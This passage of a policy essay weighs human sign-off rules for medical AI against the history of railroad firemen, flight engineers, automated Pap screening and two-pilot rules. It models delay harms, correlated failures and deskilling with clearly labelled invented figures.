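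The Utah board has a stronger case that it was protecting patients. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that does not represent doctors, wrote to the state in May to support the board's call for a suspension. Outside testers had also found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, according to News From The States. However, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents while physicians were checking every renewal.

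Some of the evidence is ambiguous. Doctors would lose income if patients no longer needed appointments to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder also hopes AI will eventually let each doctor manage thousands more patients, which would presumably require fewer doctors. The complaint about consultation fits a third motive, a wish to keep authority over medical practice, which need not involve money.

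A better test would be whether the board applies the same standard when it would burden its own members. If every renewal needs a fresh assessment, the board should also object when a covering doctor approves a queue of requests without looking at recent blood tests. Its letter does not mention this practice. Another test would be to offer the board a safeguard that earns doctors nothing, such as a compulsory blood test at an independent laboratory before the AI may renew certain drugs. The board should be willing to discuss this if safety is its only concern, but would probably find another objection if it is protecting appointments.

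A board may also have both motives. Carollo and colleagues found that states were more likely to license occupations in which mistakes could seriously harm consumers, and tended to license them earlier, though competition and lobbying also played a part. If a profession profits from a rule, the profession's evidence for it deserves close examination, but the rule may still be necessary.

The same scrutiny should apply to those who want to end the rule. Suhail earns his living by reading scans, but Katz's budget would benefit if fewer radiologists read them, and he spoke of "major savings". He also argued that AI could give more women access to breast screening. How a hospital spends the savings would be one indication of how much access matters to it. A hospital that put access first would spend part of them on staff to examine the additional women recalled under a strategy like AITIC's.

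## How long earlier staffing rules lasted after the technology changed

Earlier staffing disputes give a rough idea of how long such obstacles can keep a person in a job that technology has changed. The lag runs from when the technical case for the person weakened to when the requirement ended, and choosing both dates takes some judgement. Long disputes leave far more records than short ones, so long-lasting rules are easier to find. The cases below therefore include a rule that a regulator relaxed within three years and one that the evidence still supports.

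### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal and tended the fire while the engineer drove. Diesels have no fire to tend, and in the 1920s some American railroads ran them without a fireman when sorting cars in yards. But in February 1937 the firemen's union and most of the country's railroads agreed to put a fireman on nearly all diesels. The concession must have seemed minor, since the railroads later pointed out that the major lines then had only 218 diesels in service, compared with 43,624 steam locomotives, and that six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. This history comes from Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel that President Reagan appointed to investigate a later stage of the dispute. In the board's view, the fireman's duties had disappeared by 1960.

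Ending the requirement took much longer:

1. In February 1962 a presidential commission recommended that railroads hire no new firemen for freight and yard work. It had held 96 days of hearings, but the railroads and unions changed very little as a result.
2. In August 1963, with a national rail strike imminent, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators' award that November let railroads remove most firemen from freight and yard diesels, though the union could choose 10% of the jobs to keep. About 18,000 jobs went in two years.
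3. The award then expired. The union asked for most of the jobs back, and the courts ruled that the cuts already made would stand but that railroads could make no more under the award.
4. In July 1972, after another strike and another presidential board, the two sides agreed that no particular freight or yard train had to carry a fireman. Each railroad still had to employ a pool of them, partly as trainee engineers.
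5. In 1985 about 5,000 firemen's jobs remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The firemen's committees rejected a settlement by 46 votes to 43, and Emergency Board No. 208 recommended ending the job by attrition.

Counting from 1960, the first large cuts came after three years, the requirement to put a fireman on particular trains ended after 12, and the job itself lasted at least 25.

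Firemen had other work. They kept a lookout and could take over if the engineer fell ill, so the 1963 arbitrators called it irresponsible to claim that they did nothing. But on most freight trains a brakeman already rode in the cab and could do the same. The arbitrators thought firemen were still necessary on yard engines without a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the engineer lets go. The union also argued that railroads needed firemen because engineers came from their ranks, and the 1972 agreement set up a formal programme to train firemen as engineers.

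The 1972 settlement owed much to a 1969 merger of the firemen's union with those of the brakemen, conductors and switchmen. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970) explained that the fireman's and brakeman's jobs could feasibly be combined because one union now represented both. The board proposed that railroads hire no more firemen and protect the existing ones. It also concluded that imposed solutions had failed, since the 1963 award had become "a battleground for litigation".

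The cuts' effect on safety is unclear. The union gave the 1970 board statistical evidence linking the loss of firemen to rising accident rates, but the railroads disputed it, and the board did not find it compelling enough to bring firemen back. By then, railroads were spending $179 million a year on firemen and estimated that restoring the 18,000 jobs would add $233 million. The two amounts together equaled about two thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969.

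### State full-crew laws

Even a complete settlement between the railroads and the union would not have removed every fireman, because some states required them by law. Arkansas had two such full-crew laws. A 1907 law required freight trains of more than 25 cars to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen, and a 1913 law covered switching in certain cities. Short railroads were exempt. A railroad spokesman told the Senate in 1963 that laws in 13 states, including Arkansas, protected 25.9% of firemen's positions in freight and yard service.

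The railroads argued that the 1963 arbitration law had overridden these state laws. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co* (1966), finding that Congress had wanted only a temporary answer to the threatened strike. A lower court then heard evidence on whether the Arkansas laws still made trains safer. It found that they had "no substantial effect on safety of operations" and struck them down as unconstitutional.

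In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Railroad accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966 while crews were shrinking. The lower court had noted that the rise began before the cuts and considered blaming crew size speculative. But railroad employees had described incidents in which a fireman's lookout helped prevent a serious accident. The justices thought the evidence was conflicting and held that the legislature, not a court, should decide how much to pay for more safety. Arkansas voters had decisively rejected repeal in a 1958 referendum.

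The railroads lost even though they had persuaded a trial court on the facts, so a court challenge to a sign-off rule whose technical justification has weakened may also fail. If the evidence is mixed, a challenger will probably need the legislature to act, and even then the legislature may make only part of the change. In 1960, New York's Public Service Commission recommended repealing all three of the state's full-crew laws. Six years later the legislature repealed two of them but kept the one that required a fireman in the cab.

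### The third person in the cockpit

The flight engineer was the third member of an airliner's cockpit crew, after the captain and copilot. In 1948 federal regulators required one on every transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Most manufacturers had opposed adding a third crew member, and airline representatives argued that domestic flights no longer needed the engineer's traditional duties, such as repairing aircraft at remote airfields. Pilots and flight engineers replied that air traffic was increasing and large aircraft were becoming more complex.

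The rule used weight as a stand-in for the crew's workload. A 1964 federal study recommended considering workload directly, and in April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test for new aircraft. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. This chronology is from *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

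Union contracts kept a third crew member in the cockpit of some 737s. In 1970 an arbitration panel required three-person cockpit crews on United's 737s for the length of the next contract, after arbitrators had found that a third person would help while the aircraft was new. Western, Wien and Frontier followed. Frontier's pilots gave up the third position in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over it in 1977 and accepted two-person crews in 1979, after President Carter had appointed a board to settle the dispute. United and Western still flew the 737 with three-person crews in 1981, 14 years after the FAA had certified it for two.

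By then the pilots' main union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), was objecting to two-person crews on a new version of the DC-9. President Reagan asked McLucas and colleagues whether such crews were safe, both on that aircraft and on planned jets such as the Boeing 757 and 767. They compared accidents on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
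|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Most of it came from the Boeing 747, and many of the 747's accidents were turbulence injuries. The task force concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews and that safety did not justify a third member.

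Some evidence did favor three-person crews. In voluntary safety reports, two-person crews seemed to describe straying from their assigned altitude more often. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first. But if all three people were equally good at spotting traffic, each would be first about a third of the time, so the figure does not show that two people would have missed those aircraft. The task force considered the voluntary reports too unreliable to settle the question. It also found that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, which is a reason to be cautious about professionals' opinions of an arrangement they have not tried.

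The task force could study the question properly because it had a better comparison than the railroads ever had. The FAA had changed its rule 16 years earlier, and two-person crews had since made more than 19 million departures while other airliners continued to fly with three.

### Automated smear screening

Laboratory staff traditionally examined each cervical (Pap) smear under a microscope for abnormal cells. In September 1995 the FDA approved a machine, AutoPap, to recheck smears that staff had already read as negative. Its manufacturer, NeoPath, then sought permission for the machine to screen smears first, with no human review of those it rated least likely to be abnormal.

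An FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996. NeoPath submitted results from about 31,500 slides in August 1997 (Medtech Insight, *In Brief*), and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 to recommend approval with conditions (The Gray Sheet, *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*). On 5 May 1998, the FDA approved the new use, allowing AutoPap to identify up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully as needing no further review (FDA, 1998). This was less than three years after the machine's first approval and about nine months after NeoPath submitted the new data.

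The evidence was strong for its time. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than standard practice at the time. NeoPath had to persuade only one regulator about the device, and asked it to let at most a quarter of slides go without human review. Laboratory staff would still read the rest, so their jobs were in less danger than the firemen's.

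The FDA allowed laboratories to use the machine this way but did not require it, and a study completed before approval cannot show how patients fared afterwards. Automated screening also did not simply expand to larger shares of slides. The agency cleared another product, the *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*, to assist in primary screening, with people still interpreting the slides.

### Two-person train crews

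Crew size on American freight trains is still disputed, although crews are far smaller than the six people Arkansas once required. Rinehart wrote in August 2026 that the US requires two crew members on board, while one is enough in European countries.

The European practice shows that one person can run a train, but it is weak evidence about American freight lines, where trains are generally much longer and heavier and may break down many miles from help. A second crew member can walk back along the train to find a fault while the engineer stays at the controls. A railroad that wanted to drop the second person would have to show how someone else would do that work, and compare accidents and delays on similar routes with one and two people aboard. The length of the dispute doesn't show whether the second person is still needed. The fireman's case was easier because diesels had removed his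 main task.

### The two-pilot rule

The two-pilot rule has the best evidence in its favour. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any jet, or by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

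*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews with industry, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. European pilots are already allowed to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and then have 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. Under the proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), a pilot would be away from the controls for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, which is a long time if the other pilot needs help at once.

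The simulator experiments did not find that grogginess worsened the crew's performance when an emergency ended the rest early. But crews reported that they had trouble working as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. Many also struggled to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping, especially if that pilot was the captain.

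In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety with one pilot at the controls "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, physical needs such as going to the toilet, and the difficulty of detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

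This finding doesn't prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise would be more dangerous. One of the experiments had few participants, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot. But keeping the rule is reasonable for now, because the study identified specific tasks that the second pilot still performs, and the companies proposing the change should have to supply the missing evidence.

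EASA plans to develop the new technology in ordinary two-pilot flights first. That is safer than starting with one pilot, but it will produce a supervised record with the same weaknesses as the one in Utah. Such flights can show whether a monitor detects an incapacitated pilot, but it is much harder to learn from them whether a lone pilot would stay alert for two hours.

ALPA now defends two pilots as firmly as it once defended three. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* describes the union's safety case for a third crew member on early 737s, as an additional set of eyes, ears and hands. Critics could reasonably point out that the union was wrong about the third seat, but that only justifies checking its arguments carefully. A third crew member adds to two people who can already check and replace each other, whereas removing the second pilot leaves nobody in the cockpit to check or replace the first.

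### Comparing the lags

The table counts from the date when the technical case clearly weakened. Where a requirement ended in stages, it gives each one.

| Requirement | Technical case weakened | Requirement ended | Lag in years | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen on freight and yard diesels | 1960 | 1963 for most jobs cut, 1972 for particular trains, after 1985 for the job itself | 3, 12 and more than 25 | Arbitration, a union merger and job protection |
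| Arkansas full-crew laws | 1960 | Still in force in 1968 | More than 8 | Neither a referendum nor the courts ended them |
| Flight engineers on heavy aircraft | 1964 | 1965, for new aircraft | 1 | A workload test |
| Third crew member on the 737 | 1967 | 1976 at Frontier, 1979 at Wien, after 1981 at United and Western | 9, 12 and more than 14 | New contracts and a presidential board |
| Human review of every cervical smear | 1995 | 1998, for up to 25% of slides | Under 3 | A prospective study |
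| Two people on US freight trains | Disputed | Still in force | Unknown | |
| Two pilots on airliners | Not yet shown | Still in force | None | |

Some of these lags would be longer or shorter with a different starting date. If the aircraft manufacturers were right in 1947, for example, the flight engineer rule was unnecessary for all 17 years it lasted. The smear-screening lag would be less than one year if it were counted from NeoPath's new data instead of the machine's first approval.

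Staffing rules changed soonest after the technology did when one regulator could decide and apply the change to new equipment or a limited share of cases. They lasted longest where a union contract protected people already doing the job. A sign-off rule that depends mainly on a product regulator might therefore change within about three years of good evidence, while one also protected by contracts and state laws could easily last 10 to 25 years. These estimates are rough because they rest on a handful of American cases.

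Payments and job guarantees helped to end the disputes but also prolonged them. Under the 1963 award, firemen with up to two years' service left with severance pay. Most of those with two to ten years kept their rights unless the railroad moved them to a comparable job, with earnings guaranteed for five years. Those with more than ten years generally kept their jobs. If a railroad promises a 30-year-old a job until retirement, the role may survive for another 30 years. That can be a good bargain for both sides if the railroad stops hiring replacements. But buyouts were not enough without the union's consent. The 1962 commission had proposed generous ones, and the parties could not agree.

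Equipment designed without the role also helped end staffing rules, but slowly. The 737 needed only two people in the cockpit, yet some airlines used three for more than a decade. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reported that Australian airlines had ordered three-person versions of the next generation, the Airbus A310 and Boeing 767, even after what it called a first-round win for two-person crews.

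Outside commissions had mixed results. In Canada, the firemen's union agreed to trains without firemen after a royal commission found that freight and yard diesels didn't need them. In the United States, official bodies reached much the same conclusion in 1962, 1963, 1970 and 1985. The 1981 aviation task force had to advise on the new DC-9 and on jets the FAA had not yet certified, but it could draw on years of flights with two-person crews. A commission on a sign-off rule would probably achieve more if a regulator had first allowed some unsupervised use and collected the results.

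### Where the comparison fails

The fireman is a poor model for a professional reviewer because the fireman's main task disappeared. A radiologist who checks an AI system's work has a task as long as the system makes mistakes. The task gets harder as mistakes become rarer, and the radiologist may do it badly, but it doesn't end on a single date. A hospital has to measure the errors that review removes and adds, and do so again whenever the software changes. Diesel locomotives needed no fireman in 1960 or in 1985, but an AI system may go through several versions even if the rules lag the technology by only three years.

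Unnecessary locomotive firemen mostly cost money, but an unnecessary reviewer can also overrule correct outputs. A sign-off rule that long outlasts its technical justification may therefore harm patients or clients as well as raise their bills. Airlines similarly argued that a bored flight engineer could distract the pilots, but the accident data did not show that flights with an engineer were less safe.

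Failures are also easier to count in transport. Investigators examine every serious airline accident, and the task force could calculate the number of accidents per departure. A bad contract or a missed diagnosis may stay hidden for years, which makes disputes over sign-off harder to settle.

Smear screening is the closest comparison because staff were making the same kind of judgement as the machine. The two-pilot rule is more useful for assessing oversight by a human on the loop. Like the sleeping pilot, a clinician who steps in only when an alarm sounds needs time to understand the situation, even with the authority to take over.

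## Weighing the case for relaxing against the case for keeping

A review can reduce errors and still do more harm than good if patients fall ill while they wait for it. A review that hardly ever changes a decision can still be worth keeping if it would stop one rare fault from injuring hundreds of people at once. Comparing error rates with and without a reviewer, or finding the break-even rate, leaves out both the harm from delay and the harm from rare, widespread faults. The simplest way to include them is to convert everything into serious injuries per 10,000 cases, though some of the arguments are hard to express in that unit.

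### People who go without

Sign-off rules do the most damage where the professionals who must sign are scarce. In an interview with Michigan Law, law professor Nicholson Price describes an AI tool that can do something patients would otherwise need an ophthalmologist for. If an ophthalmologist has to double-check the answers, a town without one gains nothing from the tool, and "you're just recreating the initial problem". The technology lobby group TechNet made a similar complaint about SB 903, the California bill on AI in mental health that the governor later vetoed. It objected that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools despite a staff shortage, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026).

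UK officials expect a 40% shortage of consultant radiologists by 2028, AuntMinnieEurope reports in an article sponsored by Hologic, which makes mammography equipment. Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck told the site that in simulations of breast screening, radiologists' workload fell by up to 57% when no human read the scans that AI tagged as normal.

Most of that saving depends on the last condition. Katalinic led PRAIM, a German study in which 260,739 women had their mammograms read by two radiologists with AI support. The radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, and they found more cancers than colleagues working without AI. But Katalinic says their workload hardly changed, because they spent longer on the suspicious scans.

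AI can sometimes shorten waits without removing human review. A district hospital in south-west London used AI to flag urgent chest X-rays. The average time from an abnormal X-ray to a CT scan fell from about six days to three and a half, and the share of CT scans done within the national target time rose from around 20% to nearly 50%. Susan Shelmerdine, a London radiologist, presented these results at a European radiology congress covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026). The results don't include what happened to the patients, so we can't tell how many injuries the shorter wait prevented, if any. They do show that a regulator should blame a sign-off rule only for the delay that would remain even with faster review.

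### Checks that reassure without protecting

A weak check can also make people think a system is safer than it is. *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet) argues that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (ai@cam, University of Cambridge, 2026) warns that a person may remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made.

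These are arguments rather than measurements, but the Los Angeles court's hurried checks of default judgments are a real example. A debtor who assumed a qualified person had properly checked the claim could easily have been wrong.

The harm from this reassurance depends on what people would have done without it. If a hospital relies on a sign-off that prevents 0.3 injuries per 10,000 cases, and would otherwise have paid for an audit that prevented one, the result is 0.7 more injuries per 10,000 cases. If the hospital would otherwise have done nothing, even a weak review is a small gain. Patients may also take fewer precautions. Someone who thinks a doctor has checked for drug interactions may not ask the pharmacist.

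False reassurance is therefore as much a reason to improve a check as to drop it. Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* summarises a paper in which van de Sande and colleagues propose giving reviewers knowledge of the system and the time and authority to challenge it. A hospital that cannot provide these should at least tell patients that nobody examines each case closely.

### A worked comparison

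In an example with invented figures, an AI system renews prescriptions, and 4 in every 10,000 renewals contain an error that causes serious harm. Physician review lowers this to 3. But some patients run out of their drug while waiting for the review, and 1 in 500 of those patients comes to serious harm.

If the wait makes 2% of patients lapse, that is 200 people in every 10,000, of whom 0.4 come to harm. At 10%, it is 1,000 people, of whom 2 come to harm.

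| Serious harm per 10,000 renewals | No review | Review, 2% lapse | Review, 10% lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| From errors | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| From lapses | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3.4 | 5 |

Review is worth keeping in the first case and not in the second, although the physicians catch exactly the same number of errors in both. In general, review prevents more harm than it causes if

b > L × h,

where b is the harm that review prevents per case, L the share of patients who lapse because of the wait and h the chance that a lapse causes serious harm. Here b is 1 in 10,000 and h is 1 in 500, so review stops being worthwhile when more than 5% of patients lapse.

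That threshold depends heavily on h, which is the hardest number to find. The threshold drops to 2.5% if a lapse harms 1 patient in 250 and rises to 10% if it harms 1 in 1,000. It must also differ between drugs, as the risk of a bad renewal does.

A third option is to make the review faster. If the service could reduce lapses from 10% to 2% by hiring more physicians, total harm would fall from 5 to 3.4, whereas dropping the review would reduce it only to 4. At $5 per review, 10,000 reviews cost $50,000 and leave 0.6 fewer people harmed than no review, or about $83,000 for each serious injury prevented. Many health services would pay that if they could find the physicians.

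### When one fault reaches everyone

The comparison so far treats errors as isolated, but software can also fail in the same way for everybody, a problem called correlated failure. For example, if an update stops an AI system from recognising a drug interaction, every patient who takes both drugs is at risk until somebody notices.

If the invented service handled a million renewals a year, it would process about 83,000 a month. A fault that harmed 1% of cases for a month would harm about 830 people, compared with about 33 in an ordinary month without review.

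Even this can look tolerable when averaged over a long enough period. If 10% of patients lapse, dropping the review prevents one injury per 10,000 renewals, or 100 a year. If reviewers would have stopped the fault at once, dropping the review does less harm overall than keeping it, as long as such a fault happens less often than about once every eight years.

But nobody can know that such a fault is so rare. If the service ran for five years without one, the rule of three, applied to years instead of cases, would give an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 faults a year. With 830 people affected each time, that rate would mean about 500 people a year, or 5 per 10,000 renewals, more than all the ordinary errors combined. Even an excellent record over five million renewals would therefore be compatible with either answer.

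An average also doesn't show whether the injuries happen close together. Hospitals that can treat 33 additional patients a month may not cope with 830, particularly if the service covers one region and they all need the same treatment. The injuries may also be concentrated in one group. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. A system could have an acceptable average while repeatedly failing the same minority, and the people who decide which average is acceptable might not be the ones at risk.

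Faults of this kind exist, but no study seems to have measured how often they occur. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Michigan's MIDAS system repeated its false accusations of fraud across the state.

Human review protects against correlated failure only if reviewers have information the system lacks and somebody combines what they notice. The physicians in Utah's pilot generally did not have such information. The invented fault would produce about 27 dangerous renewals a day. If physicians caught a quarter of them, as they do with ordinary errors, they would refuse about seven on the first day. But a physician who handled 100 renewals would see only one dangerous case on average, and would have no reason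 to suspect a fault in the system. A person or program counting refusals across the whole service would have to detect it.

A daily random sample could raise the same alarm, but more slowly. Physicians checking 5% of renewals would see one or two dangerous ones each day and, at the same catch rate, refuse one about every three days. They might need two weeks to see a pattern, by which time almost 400 people would have come to harm, far fewer than 830 but far more than the 27 whom a one-day fault would harm. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how quickly a service can detect a fault and switch the system off.

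Human services can fail all at once too. Physicians trained on the same mistaken guideline will make the same mistake, and a cyberattack on the review queue would leave every patient waiting. But an error in one AI system can affect as many patients as a mistaken guideline, and do so faster.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer can take over from a failed system only if the reviewer can still do the work. The best-known evidence that this ability fades comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help endoscopists find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Among colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced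 to 22.4% in the three months after.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier endoscopists may have been less thorough. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Still, these were experienced specialists, and three months is a very short time to lose a skill.

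The London hospital that sped up its CT scans later provided a less precise example. It withdrew the AI tool in 2025 because the funding ran out, and some trainees then found they could no longer report X-rays confidently. Shelmerdine said dependency had developed faster than anyone had tracked. The radiographers, who had taken on explaining suspicious findings and arranging urgent scans, were relieved that the tool was gone.

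The size of the loss depends on how often people have to manage without AI. A service that performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year would do about 385 during a two-week AI outage, and a six-percentage-point fall in detection would leave about 23 more patients with undetected adenomas. If the AI never came back, the figure would be 600 in the first year, unless the endoscopists' skills recovered.

Sign-off rules may do little to prevent deskilling, although their defenders often cite it as a reason to keep a human involved. Merely requiring someone to approve the AI's work would probably not have helped the Polish endoscopists, who performed every procedure themselves, or the London trainees, who were still reporting X-rays. Practice without AI might help, which is an advantage of the unaided first reading that Germany requires in lung screening. A hospital could get some of the same benefit by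 having each radiologist read without AI one day a month. Evidence that such practice maintained detection rates would greatly weaken deskilling as a reason to require a signature on every case.

### Rebuilding a profession

Losing a skill is easier to reverse than losing the people who had it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that training new radiologists would soon be unnecessary. He has since revised that view, as Seth points out in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. If medical schools and hospitals had acted on the prediction, there would now be a gap of several years in the supply of radiologists, who are already scarce.

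No study seems to have measured how long a shrunken profession takes to recover, but simple arithmetic gives an idea. Take a profession of 1,000 people with 30-year careers and five years of specialist training. About 33 people retire each year and 33 newcomers replace them. If training programmes then admit nobody for ten years:

- For the first five years nothing seems to happen, because people already in training continue to qualify.
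- Numbers then fall by 33 a year. They go on falling for five years after admissions resume, because the new trainees have yet to qualify, and reach about 667.
- If programmes return to their old intake, the profession stays at about 667 for another 20 years and takes 30 to get back to 1,000.
- If they double their intake instead, recovery takes ten years from the low point, or 15 from the decision to resume. They would have to teach twice as many trainees with about a third fewer specialists.

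The delay at the start is a particular problem for a regulator, because five years after the decision to stop training, the profession would look as healthy as before.

This argument is strong against removing all of a profession's work, but not against removing part of it. The UK has a 40% shortage of radiologists, so they would still have plenty to do if they stopped reading low-risk mammograms. The greater risk may be to training, because radiologists learn what a healthy breast looks like by reading thousands of normal scans. If AI cleared all of those, trainees might see only suspicious ones. Hospitals could keep some normal scans for teaching, though trainees would know that their readings didn't affect a patient's care.

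A regulator with uncertain numbers should also consider whether a mistake can be reversed. If it wrongly keeps a review for another two years, it causes two years of delays and can then drop the review. Wrongly dropping the review does about as little harm if the reviewers are still available, but far more if they have retired. So the regulator needs less certainty to relax a rule while the profession remains intact than to relax it in a way that makes people stop entering the profession.

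### Four positions and what would change them

The main participants in this debate mostly disagree about which of these harms is largest. Some also have different patients in mind.

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that making the physician ultimately responsible poorly reflects modern medical practice. He says clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective as checkers, or both. He doesn't want them to leave the loop at once, and expects them to remain for a long time in many settings. Meanwhile, he wants hospitals to tell them exactly what their role is, train them for it, and monitor how well they and the AI perform together. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review, he wants developers to test AI as an independent tool that can work where there is little medical expertise, with experts auditing random samples of its decisions.

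Price's conclusion would not hold for a task in which ordinary clinicians with ordinary workloads caught most of the system's errors, spoiled few correct outputs and did not make patients wait. His pneumonia example suggests that audits could also produce evidence against him. Small, poorly funded hospitals would gain most from unsupervised AI, but they are also the least able to notice when a system works worse for them than it did for its developer. If audits repeatedly found such failures, the case for independent tools would be weakest in the hospitals where Price most wants to use them.

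Eric Bressman and others have proposed licensing clinical AI as if it were a clinician, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison. In an essay of September 2026, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, he calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He therefore wants independent checks of what developers promise and careful attention to the conditions of use. An agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs may earn a patient's trust if the patient's own physician recommended it, but the same software may be riskier if anyone can use it without a physician's involvement.

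Sharfstein and Price draw opposite conclusions about the same patients. People without a regular doctor lose most by waiting for a signature, but an unsupervised system may also be most dangerous for them. The invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose 10% of such patients lapse while waiting, but the AI makes 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals for them instead of 4. If physicians still catch a quarter, review prevents 2.5 injuries and delay causes 2, so the review is worth keeping. Sharfstein's distinction would matter much less if a study found that an agent's error rate was the same whether or not the patient had an established relationship with a doctor.

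The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare takes a more gradual approach. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, set it up in 2025, and it heard from more than 12,000 people. Its September 2026 blueprint recommends staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would start under close supervision and tight limits, gain fuller authorisation by performing well in real use, and be monitored for as long as it was in use. Contracts would divide responsibility between manufacturers and health services so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", in the commission's words, quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations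 for shared responsibility*.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). So far it has committed only to exploring staged authorisation. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA has promised draft guidance by December on how manufacturers may change a device after release.

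The commission has not proposed that AI should eventually work alone, as a learner driver eventually drives alone. It found that public support depended on meaningful human oversight, and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients wanted AI to support clinicians rather than replace them. In workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the top priority and human oversight was a critical condition. The two conflict whenever a reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. The commission's position would be easier to relax if people who understood this conflict, and had seen the error rates for a specific task, chose accuracy. If they still chose oversight, that would be a reason to keep it whatever accuracy trials showed.

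Radiologists disagree among themselves. Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital in Germany, told AuntMinnieEurope that AI "can and should" replace radiologists in interpreting screening mammograms, so that they see only the scans it marks as positive. Kuhl calls reading hundreds of mammograms without finding a cancer "an inhuman task". Katalinic goes less far, and considers the evidence good enough to drop the second human reader when AI is used.

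Kuhl's proposal would be hard to defend if a randomised trial found more interval cancers, especially large or invasive ones, among women whose scans no radiologist had read. The AITIC trial could not measure this. The UK's EDITH trial probably won't either, since its aim is to reduce the number of radiologists per mammogram from two to one.

Seth, a neuroradiologist who works for Rad AI, opposes replacing radiologists now. He argues that they do much more than detect abnormalities, because they must also decide what a finding means given a patient's history, symptoms and earlier scans. He also points out that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little. The salary argument responds to hospital chiefs who hope to save money, but it does not address the delays patients face when there are too few radiologists to hire.

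Seth and Kuhl disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Seth is thinking of complex scans that show dozens of organs, while Kuhl is thinking of a screening test with one main question, and would keep radiologists for the women who need further examination. Seth thinks autonomous reading will very likely become viable, but he asks for validation across varied hospitals, clear regulation and a system of accountability that protects patients when errors occur. Legislators could provide the regulation and accountability whenever they chose, so he should change his mind if validation shows that an AI system performs as safely on the scanners and patients of ordinary hospitals as it did in its trials.

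## How to relax a rule and how to restore it

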